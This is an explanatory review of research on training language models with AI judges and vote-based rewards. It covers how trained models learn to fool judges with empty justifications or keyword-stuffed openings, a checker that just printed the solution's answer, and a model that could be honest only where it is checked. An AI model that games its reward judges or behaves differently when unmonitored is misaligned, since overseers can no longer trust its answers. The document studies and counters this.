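In one problem, a customer has ordered $15 of food and needs to know how much more to order for free delivery, which starts at $18. The right answer is $3. The model gave its answer, 12, before any working, then incorrectly put the order at $18 and wrote 18 − 18 + 12 = 12.

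Using several judges didn't prevent this. Rentschler and Roberts averaged rewards from the model being trained and three frozen models from other developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model found empty justifications that most of the judges accepted. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) similarly reports that when judges share a doubt, the trained model learns to refuse to answer, and that using a jury doesn't fix this. Averaging only helps with mistakes that differ between judges.

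Other recent work has found judges just as easy to exploit. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) therefore warns against using models to judge maths without further training. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic prompt-rewriting program exploited a judge's bias towards certain keywords by making every explanation begin with a stock paragraph full of them.

Checking a judge on a few examples beforehand may give false reassurance. In the same study, developers adjusted a judge until it agreed with human labels on 80% of a 15-item sample. On the full set of 54, it agreed on only 51.9%.

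### Showing the judge a few true answers

Rentschler and Roberts then gave the judge the true answer to a small share of the training problems. With true answers for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable through the long training run. With 1%, or about one problem in each batch of 96, accuracy declined only slightly.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the problems with checked answers anchor the judge's idea of what is correct. The logarithm in the reward may also help. Suppose an empty justification raises the judge's probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99 when the judge doesn't have the true answer, but lowers it to 0.001 when it does. The gain is log(0.99/0.90), or about 0.10, and the loss is log(0.90/0.001), or about 6.8. Empty justifications therefore stop raising the average reward once the judge has the answer to about 1.4% of the problems. If the reward were the probability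 itself, the threshold would be about 9%. Rentschler and Roberts didn't test this explanation.

The true answers work like random audits. The model being trained can't distinguish the problems the judge has answers to, so it can't learn to exploit the judge only on the others. But the result comes from one small model on easy maths problems, and 1% may not be enough if the judge has more weaknesses or mistakes are harder to recognise.

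### Choosing which answers to check

Checked answers can also supplement majority votes. *TraPO* (2025) combines a fixed set of labelled questions with rewards for agreement on the rest, and *GeoMin* (2026) uses a small labelled set to filter the unlabelled questions. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead selects which questions to have checked during training. This is a practical version of the inspector's problem of deciding when to test.

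The researchers first trained models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on the DAPO maths problems in three ways. Models trained with true labels kept improving, while those trained with majority-vote labels improved and then collapsed. In the third version, training stayed stable when the researchers used the true answers to find the questions with wrong majority votes and left them out.

This is strong evidence that wrong votes cause the collapse, although leaving them out also removes many of the hardest questions. The share of correct votes also fell before accuracy did, as would happen if the model were learning from its own wrong answers. These results don't contradict Wilson and colleagues' finding that wrong votes did little harm early in training. Their run used four times as many questions per step and was much shorter than these, which lasted over 500 steps.

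To decide which wrong votes are most worth correcting, Wang, Lu and colleagues compare the advantages that GRPO would calculate from the true answer with those it would calculate from the vote. If A and Ã are the two lists of advantages for a question's G responses, the corrective advantage gap is

‖A − Ã‖ = √[(A₁ − Ã₁)² + … + (A_G − Ã_G)²]

In one of the paper's examples, a model answers a question eight times. The answer 3 wins the vote with two responses, and only one response gives the correct answer, 6. Scoring by the vote gives each response with 3 an advantage of +1.73 and the correct response −0.58. Scoring by the true label would give them −0.38 and +2.65 instead. Across all eight responses, the Euclidean distance between the two sets of advantages is 4.41.

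The same formula gives the following gaps for other sets of eight responses:

| Responses | Gap |
|---|---|
| The right answer wins the vote | 0 |
| All eight give the same wrong answer | 0 |
| A wrong answer wins and nobody gives the right one | 2.83 |
| Five give one wrong answer and three give the right one | 5.66 |

The method therefore favours questions that the model sometimes answers correctly but usually answers with the same mistake. If all its answers to a question are the same mistake, there is no gap, because identical rewards produce no update with or without the true label.

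Calculating the gap requires the true answer, so the method, called CARE, predicts the gap instead. A small neural network estimates how likely each vote is to be right from the model's internal activations, the lengths of its responses and the distribution of its answers. CARE keeps the most reliable votes, which cover between 10% and 25% of the questions depending on the model, and gives less weight to those that are less likely to be right. For the other questions, a second network predicts how many of the responses outside the majority are right, which is enough to calculate the expected gap. CARE selects the questions with the largest expected gaps for checking, up to 20% of all questions, and discards the rest, which make up more than half of the total. The checked answers also help train both networks.

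These are the average accuracies on six maths benchmarks:

| Labels used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% checked at random, votes for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% with the largest true gaps checked, votes for the rest | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| CARE, 20% checked | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All checked | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

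Checking a random 20% of the questions barely helped. With the same number of checks, CARE closed 55% to 88% of the gap between using votes alone and checking every question. It requested about 3,500 labels in each of two passes through the questions, so it gained roughly 0.4 to 1 point per thousand labels. Checking all 17,398 questions gained about 0.2 to 0.5 points per thousand labels, counting each label once because training can reuse labels in the second pass.

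Discarding doubtful votes must have contributed to this gain, along with choosing the right questions, because CARE did better than a method that was given the true gaps but kept every remaining vote. Even models trained only on a random 20% of checked questions did better than those that also used votes for the rest.

The benefit was much larger on puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 12.4% before training, 9.4% after training on votes, 91.0% with CARE and 92.7% with all answers checked.

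A random 20% of true answers did little here, whereas 1% nearly stabilised Rentschler and Roberts' judge. The tasks and rewards differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable. One possible reason for the difference is that an empty justification is the same trick on every problem, so penalising it on a few discourages it everywhere, whereas correcting a wrong vote on one question may do little about a different wrong vote on another.

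### Checking answers by running code

A tool can sometimes check an answer even when no one knows the true answer. In Liao and colleagues' method, a language model reads each solution and writes a short program to calculate the answer from the original problem. If the program's output matches the solution's answer, that answer counts as several votes, usually five, instead of one.

Suppose nine of 20 responses give the same wrong answer, seven give the right one and four give something else. If two of the right responses pass the check and none of the wrong ones do, the right answer wins 15 votes to 9. If two of the nine also pass, the wrong answer wins 17 to 15.

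The method beat ordinary majority-vote training in all 15 combinations of five models and three maths benchmarks. Average gains ranged from 1.5 to 2.9 points. The largest single gain was on the 2024 AIME, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. It reached 18.3% when a model checked the solutions without running any code, so the model's judgement and the code each contributed about half of the gain. Checking also saved computation. With 16 responses per question instead of 64, accuracy was still 20.0%, and training used 60% fewer tokens, including those for the checks.

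Running a program is reliable, but the program may be wrong. The checks were right only about 73% of the time, so Liao and colleagues give unchecked answers some weight instead of discarding them. A model with 0.5 billion parameters averaged 15.7% accuracy with ordinary voting, but 14.3% with a checker of the same size. The checker often copied the answer from the solution and wrote a program that only printed it.

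The puzzles about liars are easier to translate. Each statement becomes a logical formula, and a solver can test whether a proposed solution is consistent with all of them. Majority-vote training had made a small model slightly worse at these puzzles, but training with the solver's checks raised its accuracy from 52.1% to 78.5%.

These tasks suit the method because the question contains everything needed to check the answer. A program can't calculate whether a historical explanation is sound or whether a patient should have an operation. If the checker's code is based on the same misreading of a word problem as the solution, running it will confirm the mistake.

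When an agent uses a computer, a judge can probe the live environment instead of only reading a log of what the agent did. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes a method called ProRe that works this way. The judge could, for example, check that a file exists instead of relying on a message that says it was saved. The survey describes keeping judges reliable under long training as an open problem.

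### Judges that train themselves

Another option is to improve the judge, but this usually requires people to label which of two responses is better. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a judge on its own consistency.

The judge compares the same two responses eight times, each time writing a critique and choosing a winner. Choosing the first response counts as −1 and choosing the second counts as +1. The method adds the average of the current choices to the average of the labels it gave this pair in earlier rounds, and the sign of the total becomes the new label. If the current average is −0.2 and the earlier average is 0.5, the total is 0.3, so the label favours the second response. Each choice gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. A matching choice gets a further 0.1 if its critique is among those most similar to the others.

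The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks for judges:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 70.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with human labels | 69.8% | 72.5% |
| Majority vote | 69.5% | 71.7% |
| Consistency with current and earlier choices | 71.0% | 73.5% |

The share of labels that agreed with the human ones rose from 80% to 91.5% during training. The self-trained judges also scored about one point higher than those trained on human labels, but the difference is small, and the study doesn't report repeated training runs.

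The method isn't quite free of human labels either. Liang, Liu and colleagues used them to build the training set, removing every pair on which the original model agreed with the human label all eight times. As a result, if the original model gave the same answer all eight times on a remaining pair, that answer contradicted the human label.

As with votes on maths answers, repeating the comparison only shows more clearly which response the judge already favours. Consistency doesn't in itself add information about which response is better, since a judge can be perfectly consistent by always preferring the longer one.

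Inconsistency is more informative, because if a judge reverses its verdict when the two responses swap places, at least one of the verdicts must be wrong. When a verdict counted only if it was correct in both orders, the 4-billion-parameter judge averaged 65.2% on two benchmarks after self-training, compared with 61.3% after training on human labels. Self-training can therefore remove some errors and help a judge apply what it has already learned more reliably, much as majority-vote training can improve a model's maths. However, it cannot detect a mistake that the judge makes every time.

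Liang, Liu and colleagues tested their judges on fixed benchmarks, not as the reward for training another model. The benchmark scores don't show whether a model would learn to exploit the judges' weaknesses over thousands of training steps.

### What each remedy brings from outside

| Remedy | Outside information | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| A different model as judge | What that model knows | Mistakes that both models make |
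| True answers shown to the judge | The answers to 1–10% of the questions | Tricks that the checked questions don't expose |
| CARE | The answers to 20% of the questions, chosen for their effect on training | Unreliable votes that it wrongly keeps |
| Checking with code or a solver | The result of a calculation | Questions that the checker translates wrongly |
| Probing the environment | The state of a file, page or program | Effects that don't show up there |
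| Consistency of one model | None | Any mistake the model makes consistently |

For some tasks, none of the outside checks is available during training. Career advice or a company's long-term strategy may take decades to prove good or bad, and even then nobody will know how the alternative would have gone. In other cases, such as the quality of a poem, there may be no fact to check, and people's opinions are the best available standard. Developers could still use a judge for such tasks, but it would be difficult to stop training before the model learns to fool it. Rentschler and Roberts could see the collapse only because they had the true answers to the maths problems.

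If developers mix in checked questions from other subjects, such as maths, the model may not learn to be honest everywhere. It can easily tell a maths problem from a request for career advice, so it could learn to give sound answers to the first and merely persuasive answers to the second. None of these experiments tested whether checks on one kind of task keep a model honest on another.
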